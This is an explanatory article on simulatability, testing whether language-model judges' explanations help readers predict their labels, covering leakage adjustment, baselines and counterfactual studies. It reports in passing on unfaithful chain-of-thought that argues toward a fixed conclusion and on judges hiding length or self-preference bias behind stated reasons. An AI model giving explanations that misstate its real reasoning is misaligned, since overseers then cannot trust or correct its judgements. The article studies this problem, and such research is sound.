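# Simulatability as a Test of Explanations for Language-Model Judgements

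## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

Simulatability measures how well someone can predict a model's output when given an explanation of the model. Machine learning researchers have studied it since the 2010s, first in fairly small statistical models and now in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write out reasons for their own answers. It matters most when a language model judges a piece of text, such as by deciding whether a post breaks a rule, what mark an essay earns, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Its output is then a category, a score or a preference, often with a few sentences of justification. Researchers can test the value of that justification by giving it to a reader, asking the reader to predict what the model will do with another input, and comparing the prediction with the model's actual output.

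### Language models that label and grade

A language model can do this work in two roles. As an evaluator, it receives input such as a question and a candidate answer, perhaps with a scoring guide, and returns a score, a ranking or a preference. As an annotator, it labels raw text for later analysis or training. The distinction comes from *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that found 650 papers on models as evaluators in the main archive of language-processing research. In either role, the model is the judge that needs explaining.

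The use of language models as judges has spread well beyond computer science. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) attribute its popularity, including in the social sciences, to low cost, scale and good agreement with human ratings, but note a growing body of work in which researchers question whether these judges measure what their users think they measure. They cite a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that model judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the order of the answers decided it.

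Social media companies have gone furthest in handing such decisions over. Meta plans to move more than 90% of its review work for some content formats to AI by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. In November Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. The company replied that in its latest tests they make 13% fewer mistakes than people do, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms should use language models for this at all. (The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions.)

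A user whose post is removed will want a reason, and so will the employee who handles the appeal. Language models can give reasons in two forms. A chain-of-thought explanation is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and a post-hoc explanation is a justification that it writes afterwards. These models produce text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so only reasoning written before the label can influence it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore conjectured that chain-of-thought explanations would be more revealing. The conjecture was risky because chain-of-thought reasoning has a well-known failure, described by Hase and Potts (2026) in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, in which the model's written reasoning uses evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems to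 have been fixed from the start.

### Four questions about one label

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two models that classify messages by reasoning from a policy written by the developer, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* notes that they provide their full chain of thought. Suppose a judge of this kind labels posts as violent or not, and its whole policy is that a post is violent if it threatens or encourages physical harm to a real person. Someone posts "I'll break his jaw when he gets off that bus." The judge labels the post violent and writes, "The writer threatens to injure a particular man."

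Whether the label is correct depends on the post and the policy. A second moderator could settle it without reading the explanation.

An explanation is plausible if it seems true and sensible to a reader. This one is plausible because the post contains a threat and the policy forbids threats.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the output. That depends on the workings of the judge, which the moderator can't see. This judge might label a post violent whenever a verb describing damage appears next to the name of a body part. If so, the label did not depend on whether the post was a threat, even though the sentence about the threat accurately describes the post.

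A reader can also use an explanation to predict the judge's label for a new case. Suppose a boxer posts "I'll break his jaw in round two" on the eve of a bout. Based on the explanation (a threat to injure a particular man), the moderator would expect the label "violent". If the judge makes an exception for sport and answers "not violent", the explanation has misled the moderator about this case, however good it was for the first. Simulatability concerns whether an explanation leads to correct predictions about new cases. The predictor is the person or second model that makes these predictions.

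These properties can occur in almost any combination. For example, suppose a judge labels every post containing the word "knife" as violent and explains each label by pointing to that word. Its explanations are faithful and anyone can predict its labels, but it wrongly labels recipes that mention a knife as violent.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many papers conflate the two. They worry about a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an explanation nobody believes. They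 also argue that asking people to rate faithfulness is hopeless, since anyone who understood the model well enough to rate the explanation would not have needed it.

That argument explains much of the appeal of simulatability. Anyone can check a prediction against the judge's next label, even though its true reasons can't be observed.

### From following the arithmetic to guessing the output

Simulatability originally had a stricter meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tied it to whether a person can contemplate the entire model at once. In practice, the person had to be able to take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A small decision tree meets this standard, but a large enough tree does not, and neither does a linear model with a great many inputs. Lipton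 therefore denied that decision trees and linear models are interpretable by nature. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition so limited that the disagreement could span only a few orders of magnitude. A model with billions of parameters is far too large to meet the standard.

Lipton distinguished this sort of transparency from "post-hoc interpretability", which includes verbal explanations, visualisations and comparisons with similar cases. People may learn something useful about a model from these methods without learning how it works. Later tests apply Lipton's term "simulatability" to post-hoc methods.

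In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought the field relied too much on researchers recognising a good explanation when they saw one, and they proposed experiments instead. In one of these, forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If the model mistakenly labels a recipe violent, the correct prediction is therefore "violent".

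The other experiment is counterfactual simulation. In its first version, the person received an input, the model's output and an explanation, and had to work out how to change the input to get a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead altered the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the model's outputs, which is far easier to run at scale than asking people to devise edits. Later work on language models has mostly kept their version, so a counterfactual is now a related or altered input on which someone has to predict the model's output.

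One of their items shows how the test works. A classifier had labelled the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." One of the explanations came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word pushed the label towards positive or negative. It listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words and "sucks" as the notable negative one. Both positive words remain in the altered version, and "bothers" is about as negative as "sucks", so a reader who trusts the explanation should expect the label to stay positive, and it did. People who saw this explanation or one from another successful method got three of six answers right before seeing it and five of six afterwards.

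With language models, the counterfactual can be a separate question rather than an edit of the original input. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too. That answer would be false, but if the model gives it, the explanation has allowed the reader to predict the model correctly.

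### When the explanation contains the answer

Forward simulation fails as a test of an explanation's reasons when the explanation also states the output, a problem called leakage. If the judge's explanation had begun "This post is violent because…", a predictor would guess "violent" just as confidently whatever reasons followed, so a correct guess would be no evidence about those reasons.

An explanation can leak the label without stating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a predictor can recover the output from the explanation alone. By that standard, it estimates that about 85% of human explanations leak for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% for a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This leakage is a problem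 for scoring the explanations, but Hase and colleagues don't regard it as a defect in the explanations themselves. It seems not to be one, since a good reason normally points towards its conclusion.

Their correction works as follows. For each item the predictor makes three guesses at the model's output: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the guess from the explanation alone is right, the item goes into the leaking group; otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group. Within each group one takes the predictor's accuracy with input and explanation, and subtracts its accuracy with the input only. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is the plain average of the two results:

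LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₀ is the improvement in the non-leaking group and LAS₁ the improvement in the leaking group. The groups count equally whatever their sizes, so a large pile of leaking explanations can't swamp the rest.

Suppose the violence judge explains its labels for 100 posts, and 90 of the explanations leak the label. For those 90 posts, the predictor gets 63 labels right from the posts alone and all 90 with the explanations, a gain of 30 percentage points. For the other 10, it gets 7 right from the posts alone and 6 with the explanations, a loss of 10 points. Across all 100 posts, the explanations appear to raise accuracy from 70% to 96%, but the LAS score is only 10, the average of 30 and −10.

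The reversal can be sharper in real data. On the sentence pairs, one of the systems that Hase and colleagues tested wrote its explanations from the input alone. Given the input and explanation, the predictor correctly guessed that system's labels 93.7% of the time, but the system's LAS score was −15.8 because the explanations that did not leak the label tended to mislead the predictor. A related system, which wrote its explanations with the label already fixed, scored 4.3, the same as human explanations.

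The adjustment is still rough. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% account for half the score. The grouping also depends on the predictor's guesses, and with only two labels, a predictor with no information would "recover" the label half the time. Hase and colleagues used a trained language model as their predictor, and three of them checked it by doing the same task on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated with the model's at 0.53, and their item-by-item scores at only 0.29.

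A counterfactual avoids the problem more directly. The explanation "This post is violent because the writer threatens a particular man" reveals the label of the bus-stop post but not the label of the boxer's. To predict the boxer's label correctly, the predictor has to use the reason after "because". Chen and colleagues also give a practical reason to prefer this test. A person who must read a new explanation for every input learns about the model very slowly, so a useful explanation should carry over to other inputs.

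Testing with counterfactuals raises two further problems. First, some counterfactuals can't be answered from the explanation. A reader can't predict from a remark about threats, for example, how the judge will treat a photograph of a wound. Chen and colleagues therefore score only the counterfactuals that a reader can settle from the explanation, and separately measure how varied those are. Second, the original label can still act as a hint. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call attention to anchoring, where a predictor repeats the model's first answer for the new question. If most of the counterfactuals are near copies of the original, this strategy will do well. Hase and Bansal guarded against it by choosing altered inputs so that the model's output stayed the same only half the time.

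### The two-phase test

A predictor may do well for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. Most people can tell that a death threat will get the label "violent" and a cake recipe won't. To find out what the explanation adds, one needs to know how well the predictor does without it, and so the usual experiment has two phases. For the violence judge it would go like this:

1. Run the judge on a post and keep its label and its explanation.
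2. Choose counterfactual posts, run the judge on those as well, and hide the results.
3. Show the predictor the original post, its label and a counterfactual post, and ask which label the judge gave the counterfactual.
4. Ask again, with the same material plus the explanation.
5. Compare both sets of guesses with the judge's real labels.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put the two phases in symbols. Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the model's answer to it, *e* for the explanation, *x*′ for the counterfactual and *P* for the predictor. The first guess is *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′) and the second is *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′). Nothing differs between them except *e*. The score is the difference in accuracy, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write as:

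simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Suppose the predictor guesses the judge's labels on 100 counterfactual posts. It gets 70 right without the explanations and 82 right with them, so the simulatability gain is 12 percentage points. A researcher who skipped the first phase would report 82% and wrongly credit the explanations with all of it.

The baseline can be much higher than 70. If 95 of every 100 posts on a platform are harmless, and the judge labels them so, a predictor who always answers "not violent" scores 95 without having learned anything. A related problem is that people can score well by giving the true label and ignoring the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal balanced their explained inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Hong and Roth presented the model to human participants as a robot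 and explicitly told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion.

Human predictors raise a further concern because they see the same items twice. Hase and Bansal repeated the items deliberately, so that differences in item difficulty would not affect the comparison between phases. But someone who scored poorly at first through bad luck will tend to improve on the second try, with or without help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest improvements came from groups whose starting scores were about average or better, so luck is unlikely to account for those improvements. A language model used as the predictor can answer each phase with no memory of the other.

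A gain of 12 is also a net figure. The explanations might have corrected twelve wrong guesses and spoiled none, or corrected twenty and spoiled eight. To separate these cases, Hase and Potts score an item +1 if the predictor is right only with the reasoning (in their terms, actively helpful) and −1 if it is right only without it (actively harmful). Hong and Roth give an example of each from their reading-comprehension experiment. In the first, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor initially guessed that the model would give a date. After reading the model's chain of thought on an earlier question, which stated that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly switched to "no answer". In the second, the predictor had correctly guessed which man the model would identify as a suspected killer, but after reading the chain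 of thought it wrongly switched to "no answer". For a moderator who relies on explanations, the spoiled guesses may matter more than the average.

The size of a gain also depends on the predictor. Hong and Roth's first study used a weaker and a stronger language model as predictors. On questions with some added context, the weaker model predicted 40.5% of the answers before seeing any explanation and the stronger one 62.7%, so the stronger one had less room to improve. Some researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which in the 70-to-82 case means dividing 12 points by 30. This puts gains from different baselines on one scale, but the result still depends on the predictor and the posts as well as the explanations.

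### Where simulatability and faithfulness part

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping people predict it. Chen and colleagues give the example of offering the model's raw weights, all its matrices of numbers, as the explanation. No explanation could be more faithful, since the weights produced the output, but no moderator could read them and say how the judge will label the boxer's post. A computer could predict the label by running the model, so the example depends on who is predicting. Chen and colleagues choose to test whether human readers can predict the model, because they are the ones who need the explanations.

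A false explanation can also improve predictions. The judge described earlier reacts to a damage verb next to a body part, but its explanations cite threats. In ordinary posts the two mostly coincide, because people who write "break his jaw" are usually threatening someone. A predictor who believes the explanation will therefore guess better, perhaps getting 82 right instead of 70. The explanation and the mechanism lead to different labels on posts like "The surgeon had to break his jaw to reset it", but a test set drawn from everyday traffic may contain very few of those.

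Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests that equate matching a model's decisions with being faithful to it assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is somewhat plausible when the models are compared on every conceivable input, but plainly too strong when they are compared on a hundred posts. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. These users are deciding whether to believe the system, not predicting its output, but a pattern in the explanations would also help with prediction, even if the explanations were false.

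Mayne and colleagues nonetheless use simulatability gain as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation *should* help an observer predict the model on related inputs, which seems right as long as the explanation is in readable prose. If the predictor is competent and had room to improve, a low gain then indicates that the explanation was wrong or left out what mattered. A high gain supports a weaker conclusion, that the explanation contains information about the judge's behaviour near the original input. How much more one can conclude depends on whether the counterfactuals included cases where a false but convenient account would have failed.

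Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input. The gain in prediction accuracy from seeing explanations is at least a matter of degree, and researchers can compute it separately for each kind of input. If the violence judge's explanations added twelve percentage points on threats and nothing on sarcasm, a moderator would know to read only the explanations for threats.

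## The first test on language models: yes/no answers and preference judgements

Chen and colleagues describe their study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, as the first to apply counterfactual simulation to explanations written in free prose. They posted it in 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. But Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues, and Hase and Potts all build on the study's procedure or try to repair it.

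### A sandwich in Casablanca

GPT-4 answered yes when asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where, for religious reasons, people don't commonly eat pork, and that the bacon in a BLT is pork. Chen and colleagues accepted this explanation as coherent and factually correct, but wanted to know whether it would help someone predict GPT-4's other answers.

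First, a language model read the question, answer and explanation and wrote new questions to which a reader should be able to predict GPT-4's answers. Three of these were whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, whether it is hard to find a pepperoni pizza there, and whether it is easy to find a café. Annotators then inferred from the explanation how GPT-4 would answer each one. Pork belly and pepperoni are pork, so the expected answer to the first two questions is yes. The explanation doesn't indicate how GPT-4 would answer the café question, so that question was discarded. Finally, GPT-4 answered the remaining questions itself. It said that pork belly is *not* hard to find in Casablanca, so a reader who trusted its explanation would have guessed wrong.

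The main score is simulation precision, the share of usable counterfactuals on which the annotator's inference matches the model's real answer. If *C*\* is the set of counterfactuals that the explanation settles, *h*(*x*′) the answer that the annotator infers for counterfactual *x*′, and *M*(*x*′) the model's actual answer, then:

precision = (number of *x*′ in *C*\* for which *h*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*′)) / (number of *x*′ in *C*\*)

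If GPT-4 had answered yes about the pizza, its explanation would have had a precision of one half, with one hit and one miss. The question about the café would not count either way.

An explanation could get high precision by settling only questions that closely resemble the original. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second score, simulation generality, for the variety of the questions that an explanation settles. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for Christians, Americans and children, while "Muslims do not consume pork" covers much less ground. The formula is:

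generality = 1 − average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over all pairs of different counterfactuals in *C*\*

α measures how similar two questions are. Chen and colleagues tried three measures: BLEU, which counts shared runs of words; the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two questions; and Jaccard similarity, the number of words the questions share divided by the number of distinct words in both. For example, ignoring small words like "is" and "to", the pork belly question contains *hard, find, pork, belly, Casablanca* and the pizza question contains *difficult, find, pepperoni, pizza, Casablanca*. They share two of the eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25 and the generality is 0.75.

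That seems high for two questions about pork in the same city. Generality measures variety in wording, which is only loosely related to variety in what the questions test. It also doesn't depend on how many questions an explanation settles, so an explanation that settles two very different questions can score as well as one that settles ten.

### Deciding what follows from an explanation

The annotators' step is harder than the sandwich example suggests. Chen and colleagues describe a model asked whether a monkey would outlive a human. It answers no and explains that monkeys live about 20 years on average and people about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether a reader could use this explanation to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought so because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans, while others thought not because it gives no lifespan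 for turtles or sharks.

To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to decide whether the original question, answer and explanation together logically imply an answer to the new question. Annotators could use common sense. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. But "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so the annotator should discard that question.

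Annotators also had to follow two rules. First, they had to stick to the model's claims, even false ones. In one worked example, a model claims that an elephant weighs about one pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque, so annotators should predict that it will also deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger. Second, if the explanation left out a fact they needed, they had to assume that the model knew it, and they could look it up themselves. For instance, a model explains that Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars, would stick out of the Mariana Trench because it is about 22 kilometres tall and the trench is about 11 kilometres deep. To predict the model's answer about the Japan Trench, the annotator looks up that trench's depth, which is about 8 kilometres, and chooses yes.

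The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying test. Three of them judged each counterfactual, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.504 for the yes/no questions and 0.265 for a second task, in which the model chose the better of two replies.

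Chen and colleagues also tried language models as predictors, to save money. GPT-3.5 did poorly, with kappas of 0.339 and 0.058 against the human annotators. GPT-4 got 0.486 and 0.296, about the same as the human annotators got with each other. They therefore used only GPT-4 for the preference task and kept people for the yes/no questions. They suggest that GPT-4's preference annotations were less noisy than people's, but a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence for that. A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is a good substitute only if the people agree reasonably well, and the human annotators did not agree well on preferences.

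### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

The yes/no questions came from StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten counterfactuals, and the annotators kept about 59% of them. The preference task used the Stanford Human Preference dataset, in which each item is a post asking for help and two replies, and the model picks the more helpful reply. Each explanation in this task had six counterfactuals, and the annotators kept about 79%.

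Precision, in per cent, was as follows:

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferences | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues regard 80 as low because a predictor guessing at random between the two possible answers would score about 50.

The results did not support Chen and colleagues' conjecture that chain-of-thought explanations would be the more revealing kind. Averaged over the two models, chain-of-thought explanations scored 1.2 points lower on the yes/no questions and 1.3 points higher on preferences. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text reverses the two results.) Chen and colleagues suggest that both kinds of explanation may fail to match the model's internal reasoning, but say this needs more experiments.

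Annotators also wrote their own explanations for the yes/no questions, to show how high a score was realistic. GPT-4 wrote counterfactuals for these explanations too, and the same annotators then answered them. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5, compared with 82.8 for GPT-4's explanations on the same questions. So people's answers can't be predicted perfectly from their explanations either, but predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were wrong about twice as often.

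Chen and colleagues also checked whether the procedure can detect a bad explanation. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it write a post-hoc explanation for the answer it had not chosen. On these questions, the model's normal explanations had a precision of 83.4, and the forced ones 38.2.

The forced score is below chance, which makes sense. Suppose a model is made to justify the claim that a pear would sink in water, and it writes that pears are denser than water. An annotator who follows the rules will predict that the model would answer that apples sink too. But when the model is asked about apples without having to justify a given answer, it answers that they float, so the annotator's prediction is wrong.

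The 45-point gap shows that the procedure can distinguish very good explanations from very bad ones, but not that the good ones describe the model's reasoning. The normal explanations in this check were all for right answers, so most of their content was probably true. A model that gets most of the relevant facts right will usually give answers that fit a true explanation, whoever wrote it, so an encyclopaedia entry on the density of fruit might well have scored about as high as the model's own explanation.

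### Convincing explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the StrategyQA explanations were. Raters saw the question and its correct answer, and judged each explanation to justify that answer well, partly or not at all. Each question had four explanations, one for each combination of two models and two explanation methods. Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly plausibility correlated with precision across the four explanations for each question, then averaged over all questions.

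They found almost no relationship, with an average correlation of 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated on ranks. Different raters' plausibility scores for the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so random disagreement about plausibility can't explain a figure so close to zero.

Noise in the precision scores might partly explain the result. Each explanation had ten counterfactuals, of which about 59% were usable, so a typical score depended on about six answers, and changing one answer would move it by about 17 points. In their first version, Chen and colleagues ruled out annotation noise in both measures as an explanation. In the published version, they rule it out only for plausibility, which seems right.

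They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their output, may not make a model any more predictable. This could happen if raters reward explanations that look correct and sensible but are no better for predicting the model. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in the study trained a model, but it is a good reason to test explanations rather than rely on readers' approval of them.

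Precision was also unrelated to generality, with correlations ranging from −0.007 to 0.048 depending on the task and the measure of similarity. Explanations that covered a wider range of questions were therefore no more or less reliable, so a researcher who wants both properties has to measure both.

### Choosing the better of two replies

The preference task is the closer of the two to the work of a language-model judge. Developers use such preferences to train other models, and Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because those models can learn any bias in the preferences.

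In one item, someone wants to add blueberries to a pound cake. The first reply advises tossing them in a little flour so that they don't sink or stain the batter. The second is from someone with the same problem who is following the thread for tips. The judge picks the first reply and explains that it "provides more specific instructions on the task". The counterfactual is about printing a design on a T-shirt. One reply describes heat-transfer vinyl step by step, and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. A predictor given the blueberry explanation should expect the judge to prefer the vinyl reply.

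Precision on this task averaged 89.0 across the two models and two kinds of explanation, compared with 79.8 on StrategyQA. But the models were less accurate on this task. They picked the reply that people had preferred 66.7% of the time, while they answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that an easy task doesn't guarantee precise explanations. They conjecture that precision has more to do with how complex the model's decision process is.

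The 66.7 is agreement with human preferences on the original posts, while the 89.0 is predictability on invented posts, for which there were no human preferences to compare with. Together, the two figures can't show how often a correctly predicted choice was also a good one. They do show that a judge can be highly predictable on a task while often disagreeing with people, which matters for anyone deciding whether to trust its labels.

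The 89.0 may also overstate how good the explanations are. Chen and colleagues gave the counterfactual-writing models three completed examples, and in all three the reply that the explanation favours, such as the vinyl reply, is also much longer than the other. If the models followed this pattern, a predictor could have scored well by always choosing the longer reply. The judge could also have been choosing the longer reply while explaining its choice by how specific the instructions were. Model judges do tend to favour longer answers, which makes this plausible. Separating the stated reason from length would have required counterfactuals that pair short, specific replies with long, vague ones.

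Another concern is that GPT-4 helped write the counterfactuals, made all the predictions, and was one of the two judges. A predictor with the same preferences as the judge can predict many of its choices without any explanation. GPT-4's explanations scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's on this task, but that could be because they were better or because GPT-4 was predicting its own choices.

### Objections to the procedure

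The most important open question is whether the predictor needed the explanation. Hong and Roth, and also Mayne and colleagues, point out that Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with explanations. They left out what is now the first phase of the test, in which the predictor answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80 could include many answers that anyone would have guessed.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, make the related complaint that it is difficult to ensure people predict from the explanation and not from their own knowledge of the world. The check with forced explanations partly addresses this. If annotators had ignored the explanations and given the true answer to each question, their precision should have stayed high when the explanations became false. It fell to 38.2, so they were following the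 explanations, or at least the answers the explanations supported. But the check doesn't show how well they would have predicted without an explanation.

A precision score without a baseline can't show whether explanations improve predictions. Later studies added a baseline without explanations and got different results. Hong and Roth found that explanations did improve predictions on StrategyQA. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five models predict, with and without explanations, how two other models, one small and one very large, would behave on altered versions of a transcript. Before any extra training, neither model's explanations helped the predictors.

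A second objection, from Mayne and colleagues, is that a counterfactual can mainly test whether the model's knowledge of the world is consistent. In one example, a model explains that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, since the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The counterfactual question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The explanation gives the pea's weight, but the predictor also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If that is 3 grams, the model will answer no and count as having contradicted itself, although it has reasoned exactly as it described. This was one of seven examples that Chen and colleagues gave the counterfactual-writing models to imitate.

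Chen and colleagues told annotators to assume that the model's knowledge was correct. This was a deliberate compromise, because finding out what a model believes about every missing fact would take too long. They suggest that in a real conversation the user could ask the model. But the compromise affects their comparisons, because a model that knows more facts will match the annotators' assumptions more often, even if its explanations are no better. This could account for part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, and perhaps part of people's lead over GPT-4, since the people who wrote explanations and the people who made predictions probably knew much the same things.

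Using entailment was meant to reduce subjectivity, but some remained. A kappa of 0.504 is moderate agreement, and the rules don't clearly answer the question about turtles and sharks. The disagreement also affects which counterfactuals are counted. For the same model and explanations, an annotator who discards every doubtful case will tend to report a higher precision than one who guesses.

Finally, the scores depend on where the counterfactuals come from. The models that wrote them were told to produce questions whose answers they could guess confidently, which favours clear cases. In a limitations section that appeared only in the first version, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that such models probably miss many relevant questions. They recommended that developers and users choose the range of inputs they care about, which for a content moderator would be the posts that actually arrive.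 Mayne and colleagues later drew their counterfactuals from real data. Hase and Potts kept only generated questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the model's, so that the predictor had to rely on the model's reasoning.

### Summaries and medical advice

All of this assumes that the model chooses from a short list of answers. A model that summarises an article could produce countless acceptable texts, and nobody could guess the exact one. Chen and colleagues proposed asking a predictor to pick the real output from among fakes. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead requires only that an explanation narrow down the possible outputs. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, a reader can expect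 the summary to mention the ceremony, even without knowing the exact wording.

They had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, break each explanation into separate points, or "atomic units". An explanation of a news summary might contain four: give the key event and its date, highlight surprising details, include quotations, and mention related earlier events. A new article is usable only if it contains material for all four. An article about a government reversing its cuts to renewable-energy subsidies had material for three, so it dropped out. For the articles that remain, the score is:

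precision = (points of the explanation that appear in the new output) / (points of the explanation)

The other task was medical advice, based on questions that patients had sent to a Taiwanese health website. In this task, the points are either facts about the patient or suggestions. The facts determine whether a new case is usable, and the predictor expects to see the suggestions again. In one example, a patient had persistent nasal discharge, frequent sneezing, and symptoms that had lasted over three months. The model's explanation mentioned diagnostic examinations such as endoscopy, a bacterial culture, and rinsing the nose with saline. The new patient's question included the same three facts in more casual language, and the model recommended an antihistamine, a saline spray, and a humidifier. Only the saline matched, so the precision was one third.

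Limpijankit and colleagues first had student annotators score GPT-4 Turbo on 45 explanation-counterfactual pairs for each task. They then used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator for three other models, starting from 250 pairs for each combination of model, task and type of explanation. The table gives precision, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | News, chain-of-thought | News, post-hoc | Medical, chain-of-thought | Medical, post-hoc |
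|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (human annotators) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Explanations of summaries were better guides to the models' judgements than explanations of medical advice in nearly every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant with human annotators. Generality differed even more between the tasks, at about 0.6 to 0.7 for news and 0.2 for medicine in the automatic evaluation. The type of explanation again had no consistent effect. For the three models that GPT-4 Turbo scored, chain-of-thought explanations did better on news and worse on medicine, but neither difference was significant with human annotators.

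Limpijankit and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between skill and knowledge. Summarising is a skill that a model applies in much the same way to every article, so it can describe its method in general terms. Medical advice depends on facts stored in the model, and a brief explanation mentions only a few of them.

Part of the contrast comes from the design. Limpijankit and colleagues instructed the models to explain summaries at a high level, without reference to specific topics, and to explain medical advice through the details of the case. That alone would make the summary explanations more general. The automated steps also worked much less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo divided 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and 74 of 76 news counterfactuals were usable, compared with 52 of 90 medical ones. One check does support the method. When the researchers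 gave the model its original explanation while it wrote the new output, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model failed to follow its own explanation, not because the scoring was faulty.

The high scores for news are harder to interpret, because this study has no baseline without explanations either. Almost any competent summary includes the main event and its date, so a reader could predict both without an explanation. The formula also counts only whether the output includes what the explanation listed, so a long output that covers everything will score well even if the explanation poorly describes how the model chose what to include.

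An accurate explanation of medical advice can still get a low score. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine someone who gets chest pain during exercise. A model might advise them to warm up properly and train less hard. If the same person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it. Both cases include the pain that the first explanation was about, so the second could count as usable, and the new advice would count as a miss. But the first explanation could have been entirely accurate, since the person hadn't yet mentioned caffeine.

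## Whether people predict better, or only feel surer

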